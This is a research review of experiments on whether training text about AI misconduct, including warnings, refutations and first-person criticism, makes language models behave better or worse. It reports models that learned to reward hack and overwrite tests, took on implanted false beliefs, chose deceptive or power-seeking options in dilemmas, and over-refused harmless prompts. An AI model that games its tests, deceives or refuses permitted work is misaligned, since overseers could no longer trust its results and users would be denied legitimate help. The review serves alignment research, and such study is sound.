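There is stronger evidence for a gap between what models judge and what they do. Adding obvious signs of a scam to some false notices lowered their credibility ratings by almost a full point on the seven-point scale, but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Gemini gave the logistics notices an average credibility rating of 1.7 and still acted on 48% of them, although it refused every request for passwords or payments. Its behaviour seems to have depended more on the kind of action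 requested than on whether it believed the notice.

Some of this may be less alarming than it sounds, because an assistant asked to put a new meeting time in the calendar often can't check the time, and a wrong entry is easy to fix. The study also did not distinguish between acting silently and acting while flagging doubts to the user. Neither point is very reassuring when the action is a payment.

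Reminding a model in the prompt of the rating it had just given reduced harmful actions by 16 points on average, about as much as the forewarning did. The reminder worked far better for Gemma-2-9B, reducing its rate to 56%. As the earlier comparison showed, the rating step itself also reduced harmful actions, mostly in tasks involving passwords and payments. Leaving it out raised harmful actions by 27 points in those tasks and by 7 points in logistics.

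### Fine-tuning on false and genuine notices

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the correct action. They trained a control version for just as long on genuine notices only. They tested the models on 204 real attacks (scam text messages and fact-checked false claims) and 203 genuine requests. The figures for trained models are averages of three runs.

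| Model | Harmful actions: untrained | Harmful actions: control | Harmful actions: defended | Genuine requests: untrained | Genuine requests: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| LLaMA, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

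This had a much larger effect than any prompt. It also improved the models' choices, whereas the forewarning had mostly made them less willing to act. With the rating step, *d′* rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 for LLaMA and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. Without that step, the models were less well protected but completed nearly all genuine requests.

The measured benefit of defensive training depends on the baseline. Training on genuine notices alone, as in the control group, made both models more likely to carry out harmful actions, presumably because every example rewarded following the notice. Defensive training cut LLaMA's harmful actions by 70 points compared with the control and by 50 points compared with the model before fine-tuning. Both reductions are large, but a developer starting from the original model will see the smaller one. The control also shows how much fine-tuning on harmless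 material can change a model, which is why the lack of such a control in the model immunization study matters.

LLaMA's protection was unreliable when no rating came first. The three runs differed so much that the 95% interval for the effect ranges from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. The training and test notices also used the same set of tools, and the researchers did not check whether the models had lost other abilities. If the genuine requests were written in a more official style than the scams, the models could have told them apart partly by tone, and a well-written scam would still get through.

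It is doubtful whether this experiment should count as inoculation. The models learned which notices to refuse by seeing the right response to each one, whereas McGuire's students learned why an argument was wrong. Any defence that trains refusals directly on examples of attacks would resemble this experiment, even if its designers had never heard of inoculation theory.

### Asking about intent before reaching a verdict

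The results of *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* look much better for inoculation by prompt. In its method, intent-based inoculation, a model first reads a text along with descriptions of five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, and answers yes or no for each aim, with a reason. The model is then given a second prompt with the text, its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and is asked whether the text is disinformation.

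The researchers tested this with five models, three standard prompts and five English datasets. They scored the results with F₁, which combines the share of disinformation that a model catches with the share of its accusations that are correct:

F₁ = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

The average score rose from 0.716 to 0.778, or about 9%. The gain was bigger for articles than for social media posts, probably because articles contain more evidence of their authors' aims. Scores also rose for articles published after the models' training data ended, so memorization alone can't explain the gain. In six other languages, the average improvement was about 20%, and it was largest in Estonian.

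Unlike a rejection rate, F₁ penalises false accusations, but it can still improve if an overly cautious model simply becomes more suspicious. In a test where 49% of the texts are disinformation, as in the multilingual data, a model that catches 60% of it and wrongly accuses 5% of the credible texts has an F₁ of 0.73. If the model becomes more suspicious with no change in *d′*, it might catch 80% and wrongly accuse 15%, which would raise its F₁ to 0.82, a gain of 13%. The reported improvements may therefore reflect better discrimination, but we cannot tell from F₁ alone.

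The first step, identifying malicious intent, also overlaps with the task of detecting disinformation. In their own dataset, the researchers labelled malicious intent only in articles already labelled as disinformation, on the principle that credible articles have none. A model that decides an article aims to undermine public institutions has therefore nearly decided that it is disinformation. Scores were generally higher when the model had identified the intent correctly, which suggests that the analysis matters, but some articles are probably just easier both to analyse for intent and to classify.

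Part of the benefit may come from thinking for longer, which can be explained without inoculation theory. One of the three standard prompts already told the models to reason carefully about context and evidence. Adding the intent analysis to this prompt improved the overall score by 4% to 7%, depending on the model. Adding it to a simpler instruction to think step by step improved the score by 6% to 23%.

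### How this compares with the dispute about people

The model experiments raise much the same dispute as research on the game Bad News. The largest gain in rejecting false claims comes from a test that contains no true claims. When researchers add genuine notices, a simple warning often makes models more reluctant to trust those as well as the false ones, and the game often had the same effect on players. Both literatures also report other results. Some videos improved people's judgement, and warnings improved the models' credibility ratings of false notices.

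Feedback seems to help both people and language models. It slightly improved the judgement of people who played Bad News, and the models that improved most were the fine-tuned ones, which were given the correct response to every notice. These models improved far more than the players did, but training changes a model's parameters directly and can repeat a lesson as often as a developer likes.

People and models also both fail to use judgement they already have. The credibility question and the reminder of an earlier rating seem to have helped the models much as accuracy prompts and payment help people. An inoculation researcher might reasonably conclude that the easiest improvement is to ask the model to rate a message's credibility before acting on it.

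In people, refutation protects belief better than supporting arguments do, at least for beliefs that nobody has challenged. But in models, adding refuted examples to a prompt that already contains a warning has so far given no further protection, and nobody has compared refutation with supporting arguments in training. The closest test of supporting arguments is the control models that learned only from genuine notices, and they became more gullible. The parallel is weak because their examples taught them to carry out requests and gave them no reasons to value honesty. Still, the result shows that good examples can teach the wrong lesson if they all show obedience.

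### From false claims to AI misconduct

In all these experiments, the model may be fooled by someone else's lies, but in an AI failure story the AI is the liar, so the model would have to resist becoming the deceiver. A model could get very good at spotting fraudulent notices and still be just as likely to deceive its own users.

The kind of error also differs. A model may not have access to the fact that makes a notice about a deadline false. But it may be able to reject an argument for deceiving an auditor from the argument alone, so a refutation could be more useful there than it was against fake notices.

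A more basic limit of prompt experiments is that they don't change the model's parameters. A warning or a refuted example in a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned, and its effect ends once it leaves the context window. If the models had learned about scams in pretraining, it isn't surprising that a few more examples taught them nothing. Refuted stories in pretraining would be part of the material from which the model first learns how AIs behave, so how well they work as prompts is poor evidence of how well they would work as training data.

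The gap between judgement and action is more likely to carry over to training on stories of AI failure. If a model can call a notice untrustworthy and then make the payment, a model could also condemn deception in a story and then deceive. A developer who trained a model on critical stories and only asked its opinion of the AIs in them would repeat the mistake of testing people only on fake headlines.

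The fine-tuning experiments change the parameters, but differently from pretraining. In this sort of fine-tuning, developers usually put the false claim in the prompt and calculate the loss only on the model's reply. The model therefore learns to write "this is false" followed by a correction, but is not trained to write the claim itself. If the same claims and corrections appeared in ordinary pretraining documents, the model would be trained to write the claims too.

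## Does a warning in the training text survive training?

A story that criticizes an AI's misconduct can protect a model only if the model learns the criticism along with the misconduct and keeps the two connected. The model might instead learn that AIs hide their mistakes and retain nothing from the paragraph that condemns them for it. Research on false facts, cheating AIs and harmful web pages gives some idea of when a warning has an effect.

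### Facts marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught language models false claims. For each claim, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

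Some of the 24 facts were invented news. Others were technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, which the researchers call egregious, included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The models usually treated the facts that weren't egregious as true, relying on them in practical tasks and defending them through four rounds of debate with another model.

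Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the invented story and identified the untrue parts. Both weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

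When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models identified the disclaimer and classified the documents as false, but training on the documents still changed the models' beliefs.

A warning may not survive training because predicting the false text lowers the training loss whether or not a disclaimer precedes it. A disclaimer that never varies also becomes easy to predict after a few documents, and the model then learns almost nothing from its words.

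Prior knowledge probably explains why disclaimers helped with the egregious facts. Models held these beliefs inconsistently even without a disclaimer. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that relied on it. In general, the more plausible a model found a false fact before training, the more firmly it believed the fact afterwards. A disclaimer may be enough to make a model reject a false fact when it has a well-learned true belief to return to, but it has no such belief about an invented news story.

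If this is right, warnings in failure stories would be weakest early in pretraining and might do more after post-training.

### Labels that a model has learned to use

Models can learn to treat some documents as better sources than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on text in which random character strings indicated whether a document was useful. In later fine-tuning, the models made more use of text that carried the "useful" string.

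Slocum and colleagues found no such preference for credible sources. They rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the models believed the false facts to about the same degree in each case. The results may differ because Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their models on what the strings meant. A model may understand the sentence "this document is false" without having learned to discount what follows it. Developers who want warnings to work might first have to teach models to use them, though neither experiment tried this with warnings in plain English.

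A label can also make a model mention a claim less often while the model still believes it. Slocum and colleagues normally put a short, meaningless tag before each document used to teach a false fact, and did not train the model to predict the tag. When the training data included both the tag and ordinary web pages, models brought up the false fact less often in unrelated conversations but still believed it when asked. A developer who labelled failure stories this way might get a model that seldom mentions AI misconduct but is just as likely to commit it.

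### Why an instruction to pretend worked

One kind of framing did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. In the prompt, they gave the false story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model did not treat the story as true.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. A simpler possibility is that the model had little to learn, because the prompt contained the story and the model could work out the right replies from it. But the longer disclaimer also summarised the story, and it did not protect the model from plausible falsehoods, so the instruction to pretend seems to have helped.

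The format mattered too. When the researchers put the same kind of instruction above documents, it prevented belief in egregious facts but only weakened belief in the other facts on a test where the model chose between a true and a false account. Simple disclaimers in conversations didn't prevent belief in the plausible facts, so the conversation format wasn't enough by itself either.

An instruction to pretend explains why the assistant gives false replies. If a user asks the assistant to play along and it says that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model can learn to give that reply without learning the false law as fact. A disclaimer doesn't explain why the assistant would say something false. Inoculation prompting, which requests bad behaviour in the training prompt, relies on a similar idea.

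It is unclear how far these findings apply to stories of misconduct. A disclaimer on a false document marks its claims as untrue, whereas criticism of an AI for lying treats the lie as something that happened but was wrong. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and note that safety applications may need to instil values instead.

### Does refuting a myth spread it among people?

Psychologists have similarly worried that repeating a myth to refute it makes the myth more familiar to people, and so more believable. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik and colleagues repeatedly told older adults that certain claims were false. At first this helped them remember that the claims were false, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claims as true. They still recognized the claims but had forgotten that they were labeled false, which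 is close to what happened to Llama.

Later research suggests that this kind of backfire is uncommon. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?*, tested the case where it seemed most likely, a correction that introduces people to a myth they have never heard. Results varied across three experiments with 1,718 people, who were tested after a week, but overall those who read a correction did not hold stronger misconceptions than those who had seen neither the myth nor the correction.

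Current evidence supports repeating a myth when refuting it. Misinformation often continues to influence people's reasoning after a correction, but a refutation rarely leaves them worse off than if they had heard nothing.

On this evidence, corrections work better on people than disclaimers did on Llama, but the comparison is unfair. A typical correction states the myth briefly and explains what is wrong with it. Slocum and colleagues' documents developed the myth at length, thousands of times, under a note that mostly just called it false. A fairer test would train a model on documents that state a false claim once and use the rest of the text to refute it.

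### Documents about a cheating AI

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, uses documents that are closer to AI failure stories. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the task's intent, as when a model rewrites a test instead of fixing its code. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated two sets of documents about a fictional Claude. In one set, Claude follows the user's intent and never reward hacks. In the other, it cares most about reward and hacks whenever it can. Both sets discuss reward hacking but include no examples of it.

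They continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and the model counted as cheating if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. The researchers also checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they were trying to maximise reward. The table gives results for the two most capable models.

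| Measure | Model | Before | After "never hacks" | After "always hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning | XL | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning | Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the topic alone can't explain why they had opposite effects on cheating. The models responded to what the documents claimed about Claude. Developers therefore may not be able to judge a document's effect by searching it for keywords.

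Even the "never hacks" documents slightly increased reasoning about reward, an unwanted effect. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents which argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. That conclusion was good, but the argument for it also taught the model to reason about reward. A refutation in a failure story could have a similar effect if the reason it gave for not lying was that the AI might get caught.

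After light post-training that rewarded only correct formatting, the "always hacks" documents also made Haiku more deceptive and more likely to flatter users by agreeing with their politics. In programming tasks, the model trained on these documents tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set and 0.01% for one trained on the "never hacks" set.

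More realistic post-training, using either imitation of example conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero. The increase in deception did too, except under one version of reinforcement learning, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5%, up from 0.1%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained under every method, though some may have been due to chance. The benefit of the "never hacks" documents survived reinforcement learning but not imitation.

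Some of the effect persisted but was hidden. In another experiment, models were trained on example answers until they showed very little reward-seeking reasoning, then on tasks that rewarded both cheating and honest solutions. All of them began to cheat more, but those earlier trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the rest.

Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary. They trained on far more text about one subject than a model would normally see, all of it at the end of pretraining. For critical framing, the bigger limitation is that their two sets of text differ in what Claude does, not in how the text judges it. The study lacks a set that describes a Claude that always cheats and explains why that is a failure. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a brief disapproving note would do little to stop the model from learning that Claude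 cheats, but a full argument might do better.

### Rewriting harmful text

The best evidence that framing can help comes from rewriting harmful text to make it more instructive. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used a language model to rewrite those scoring 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. In one example, a bare caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching was wrong.

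The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a reasoned refusal. They then turned those dialogues into articles explaining the ethics.

They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data, gave them the same safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

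| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly worse, but rewriting it made the model better. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused almost every harmful request, so testing them only at that stage would not have revealed the differences.

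In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when this material first appeared in pretraining. With ordinary text generation, models trained only on safe pages, without this material, were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that first saw it 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest. But models that started later also saw less of the material, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

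This supports the idea that a model benefits from learning about harmful things in a good context. It is weaker evidence for putting a warning next to the original text, because Maini and colleagues told the rewriting model to make each sentence safe on its own, so the trained model never had to learn the harmful version. Rewriting a failure story this thoroughly would remove the AI's argument for deception, which is the "attack" that inoculation needs. They also had no control group with neutral rewrites, so some of the gain may come from cleaner or more varied text.

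Maini and colleagues separately tested a warning label by scattering a special marker through harmful pages, so that the model learned to predict the marker where text was harmful. As the model generated an answer, a search procedure discarded continuations that the marker was likely to follow. With the marker in pretraining, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% when the marker appeared only in later fine-tuning. The label survived training mainly as an ability to recognise harm, which the search procedure used to reduce harmful answers.

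### Criticism in the assistant's own voice

A more recent experiment kept the harmful text and added criticism. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, including every document that a classifier scored as harmful. In each comment, an assistant character reflects in the first person on the preceding text, in light of a written set of values called a constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text. The model learned to predict both the documents and the comments.

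The researchers tested their models on dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than one trained without comments. Adding comments only at the end of pretraining gave no such benefit. In a smaller model, comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices by about 2 percentage points.

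Minder and colleagues compared kinds of comment in the smaller model, mainly by asking it to choose the answer that complied with the constitution. Third-person comments and plain summaries did little better than no comments at all. This is a problem for critical framing, because the criticism in a failure story usually comes from a narrator or an analyst. A model may learn from such a story that analysts condemn deception, but the assistant it later becomes may not share their view.

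The comparison may exaggerate the importance of the first person, because every model was later post-trained on answers that included first-person reflections. This suited the models that had already seen comments in that style during pretraining. In the larger model, the benefit on the dilemmas depended on this match between pretraining and post-training.

In another variation, which bears directly on inoculation, the researchers stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents but kept training it on the comments about them. Most of the improvement on the constitution test disappeared, although this change should have helped if learning to write harmful text were the main problem. At least for this purpose, learning the bad text together with the criticism worked better than learning the criticism alone. This is one result from a small model, and a multiple-choice test doesn't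 show how an AI would act under pressure.

Such training might also make models refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no extra refusals of harmless requests in their own test, but when Minder and colleagues tested the finished model from that project, it refused 33% of harmless prompts. Minder and colleagues' own small models refused between 14% and 17%. When they applied their post-training to Maini and colleagues' pretrained model, it refused about 17%, so post-training, rather than the rewritten text, probably caused much of the over-refusal.

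### Choosing a frame for failure stories

A label at the top of a document is the easiest frame to add but has the least supporting evidence. There is stronger evidence for criticism that runs through the text, gives reasons and comes from the character that will become the assistant. The evidence also supports introducing this criticism well before the end of pretraining, although Minder and colleagues found that comments introduced late were enough to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

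None of these experiments compares a refutation of an AI's reasoning with simple disapproval of the same length, or tests whether the objection works better before the AI acts than after. Minder and colleagues did move their comments from random points to the end of each document, which clearly lowered scores on the constitution test but slightly improved choices in the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest adding context to existing discussions of AI misalignment, alongside positive examples and some filtering, but did not test the added context.

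Hu and colleagues' "always hacks" documents would be a good starting point for such a test. Researchers could train one group of models on the unchanged documents and three others on versions with added text: a short disclaimer, a detailed refutation of Claude's reasons for cheating, or neutral text of the same length. If the refutation reduced cheating below the level of a model trained on none of the documents, that would be much better evidence for inoculation than a smaller increase in cheating, which would only show that the refutation had limited the damage.

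## Do stories of AI misconduct make models behave worse or better?

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They pretrained language models from scratch and varied the material about AI. Extra accounts of misconduct made a model choose misconduct more often, as the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts. But after post-training, a model that had seen such accounts throughout its training chose misconduct less often than one that had seen no extra accounts. The second result looks a little like inoculation, but it has several other possible explanations.

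### Four versions of the training text

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The *unfiltered* model trained on the text as it was. For the *filtered* model, the researchers removed the documents their blocklist flagged and replaced them with repeats of the rest. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens at both stages. One model's synthetic documents described AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well in the same situations.

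The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the dilemmas from texts on AI safety, with instructions to make the misaligned option tempting. Each model answered every dilemma in eight formats, which included both orders of the two options, so a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option half the time.

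The researchers generated matching documents for the 2,671 questions that came from blogs, essays and podcasts, averaging about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The textbook questions can show whether a model learned anything broader than the right answers to particular dilemmas, although a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same style.

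Most of the dilemmas have an obvious right answer, at least for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A few are debatable. In one, the option labeled misaligned is to obey an instruction to keep a system prompt confidential when a user asks about hidden influences.

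### Before post-training

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misconduct | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points, so something in ordinary writing about AI seems to lead models to make worse choices. The experiment can't show which writing has this effect, because the blocklist also removed a lot of harmless material, including technical articles about machine learning and a news report on a public meeting about military ethics.

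The filtered model may have behaved better partly because it had learned less. On a separate personality test, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on negative traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think this was because the filtered model had not learned well how an AI system should behave and answered closer to chance.

The extra misconduct documents raised the rate of misconduct by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. The good-conduct documents had a much larger effect, which transferred almost completely to the questions without matching documents. The experiments on timing show that bad examples can also have a large effect. When the researchers added the misconduct documents only in a final billion tokens of training after midtraining, the model chose misconduct 74% of the time on the matching questions and 68% on the others. Good-conduct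 documents added at that point reduced both rates to about 1%.

### The reversal after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The next table gives results for the questions with matching documents. The post-trained models were tested without a system prompt. "Last billion tokens" means extra training after midtraining, half of it on the synthetic documents.

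| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered text | 45% | 35% |
| None, filtered text | 31% | 31% |
| Misconduct throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misconduct in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misconduct in the last billion tokens | 74% | 46% |
| Good conduct throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good conduct in midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good conduct in the last billion tokens | 1% | 15% |

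Training on stories of good conduct kept most of its advantage after post-training. Misconduct rose slightly, possibly because the safety examples in post-training covered toxic requests and dangerous information but not deception or the pursuit of power.

Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of misconduct throughout ended eight points below the unfiltered model. The gap grew to 13 to 16 points when a system prompt described the models as AI assistants, and it also appeared on the questions without matching documents. But the models trained on these stories only late in training ended about ten points above the unfiltered model, so exposure to misconduct isn't always protective.

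A comparison between two of the misconduct models is even more suggestive. Both were trained on the same 500 million tokens of misconduct documents in midtraining, but one had already been trained on another 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining. That model chose misconduct less often than the other, both before post-training (51% against 67%) and after (27% against 45%). The early exposure may have reduced the effect of the later documents, roughly as an inoculation should.

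### Chance, imitation or resistance?

The simplest explanation is chance. The researchers trained each version only once, and their error bars reflect variation in how the questions were worded, not variation between training runs. They cite other research in which repeated training runs gave similar results, but some of their own benchmark scores vary in ways that the training text doesn't easily explain. Adding good-conduct documents throughout lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55% when the other text was unfiltered, but had almost no effect when it was filtered.

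The unfiltered model is also a poor baseline. Its pretraining came from an earlier project, and it had the strongest tendency of all the models to favour an answer because of its position. A model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50% on this test, because the test presents the options in both orders. Some of the unfiltered model's apparent misconduct may therefore be position bias. The filtered model is a better baseline in this respect. The model that saw misconduct throughout still did better than the filtered model, but only by four to eight points on the matching questions, depending on the system prompt.

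Imitation explains most of the results before post-training. Models trained on stories of well-behaved AIs chose good conduct, and models trained on stories of misconduct chose misconduct, especially if the stories came at the end of training. Late stories may have had a larger effect just because less training followed them. Imitation can't explain why a model trained on more misconduct should end up better behaved than one trained on less.

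Inoculation could explain that, but the experiment lacks much of what the theory requires. The misconduct documents usually contain arguments for the bad act but no consistent refutation. In the dilemmas, no opponent puts pressure on the model. On McGuire's account, a larger dose of strong attacks with no defence should weaken a belief, but here the model with the larger dose did better.

Tice and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that early exposure to undesirable behaviour gives post-training a clearer target. To stop a model deceiving people, post-training has to change whatever the model uses to represent deception, and a model trained on many examples may represent it more distinctly. Consistent with this, post-training lowered the rates of all three misconduct models by 23 to 28 points, but lowered the unfiltered model's by only 10. This is only mild support, because the models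 with higher rates also had more room to improve.

The clearer-target explanation also doesn't account for why the model that saw misconduct throughout improved substantially during roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, long before post-training began and while it was still receiving misconduct documents at the same rate. The researchers did not expect this and had no clear explanation. Midtraining was also when the models first practised multiple-choice questions, so part of the change may have been in how the model handled the test.

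### A parallel from toxic text

The best evidence for the clearer-target explanation comes from research on offensive language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to make polite.

They began with a toy model. A neural network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so several features share the same directions in its internal activations. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, scaled to length one, Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of that feature as its largest overlap with any other:

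*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

An entanglement of 0 means that a feature has its own direction, and 1 means that it completely shares a direction with another feature. The toy model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, so some had to overlap. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in a model's training text, its direction may likewise overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it would then damage them too.

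Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo 1B, a small language model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, in steps of 5% up to 25% of the total. They trained each mixture twice, with different random seeds. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the internal activations of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from those of the model trained only on clean text.

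The researchers tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including *steering*. They found the direction for toxicity in selected parts of the network and shifted the activations away from it while the model was writing. The table compares scores on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, for the clean model and the model trained with 10% toxic data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

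| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% toxic | Real Toxicity: clean | Real Toxicity: 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Imitating example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Learning from answer pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

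The model with toxic data was worse without treatment but better with every treatment, the same reversal that Tice and colleagues saw. The last two rows are the most relevant to that study because they resemble its two stages of post-training. Imitation brought only a small advantage, while learning from pairs of answers brought a large one.

Under steering, the benefit of adding toxic text peaked at about 10% of the training data and then shrank, although even the models with the most toxic data stayed less toxic than the clean model. Strong steering gave the best results, but it made the model with 10% toxic data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's loss rose only from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering barely changed the loss, so its result is more useful.

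Li and colleagues also tested whether training on toxic data makes a model harder to attack. They used an automated search for prompts that make a model produce harmful text. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the model trained on toxic data and 46% for the model trained without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time or more on both models.

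The 4chan posts came with no criticism or refutation, yet the model trained on them was easier to improve. If the same held for stories of AI misconduct, the benefit would come from knowing what misconduct looks like, and refutation might be unnecessary. This would not be inoculation in McGuire's sense, which depends on refuting the attack.

The parallel with toxicity is limited because deception is harder to spot in the wording of a text, so a model might not form as distinct a representation of it. Li and colleagues did not test other alignment-related features, which they left for future work.

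The same study includes a method developed by Prabhumoye and colleagues in 2023. It labels each training post as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before the post, and later prompts the model to write a non-toxic post. This lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but the score on the other test only fell from 31.2 to 30.1. Labels in the training text can evidently help developers steer a model, though not reliably.

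### What did the good examples teach?

Tice and colleagues suspect that the good-conduct documents worked so well because many of them show an AI reasoning its way to a good decision. They contrast the model trained on these documents with the filtered model, which had seen almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. They also compare the documents' effect to the way inoculation prompting gives bad behaviour a context. This is a reasonable guess, but a model could do just as well by copying the AIs in the documents.

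Their filtering experiments offer a limited test of whether accounts of misconduct add anything to good examples. If ordinary writing about AI gave a model useful practice in recognising bad behaviour, good-conduct documents should work better alongside that writing than without it. Before post-training, they worked slightly worse. The model trained on good-conduct documents throughout chose misconduct 9% of the time when its other text was unfiltered and 4% when it was filtered. After post-training the difference mostly disappeared, though the filtered model still did better under three of the four system prompts. These results give no sign that ordinary AI discussion helped, although little of it would have been the detailed criticism that inoculation calls for.

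The results with fiction were disappointing. Besides the rewritten classic novels, Tice and colleagues tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous being named with a special token, a symbol with no previous meaning. They then told the model that it was this being. It chose misconduct less often than a model trained on unfiltered text, which they take as some evidence that a story can shape a new character. But the models given these stories were also trained on filtered text, and filtering alone had already lowered misconduct by 14 points on the matching questions, so the improvement may owe little to the stories.

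### Stories in developers' own training

Anthropic had much better results with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the character it wants Claude to have. The stories significantly reduced misconduct in the test scenarios, even though they didn't involve blackmail or otherwise resemble those scenarios. In a larger experiment, documents about the constitution combined with positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

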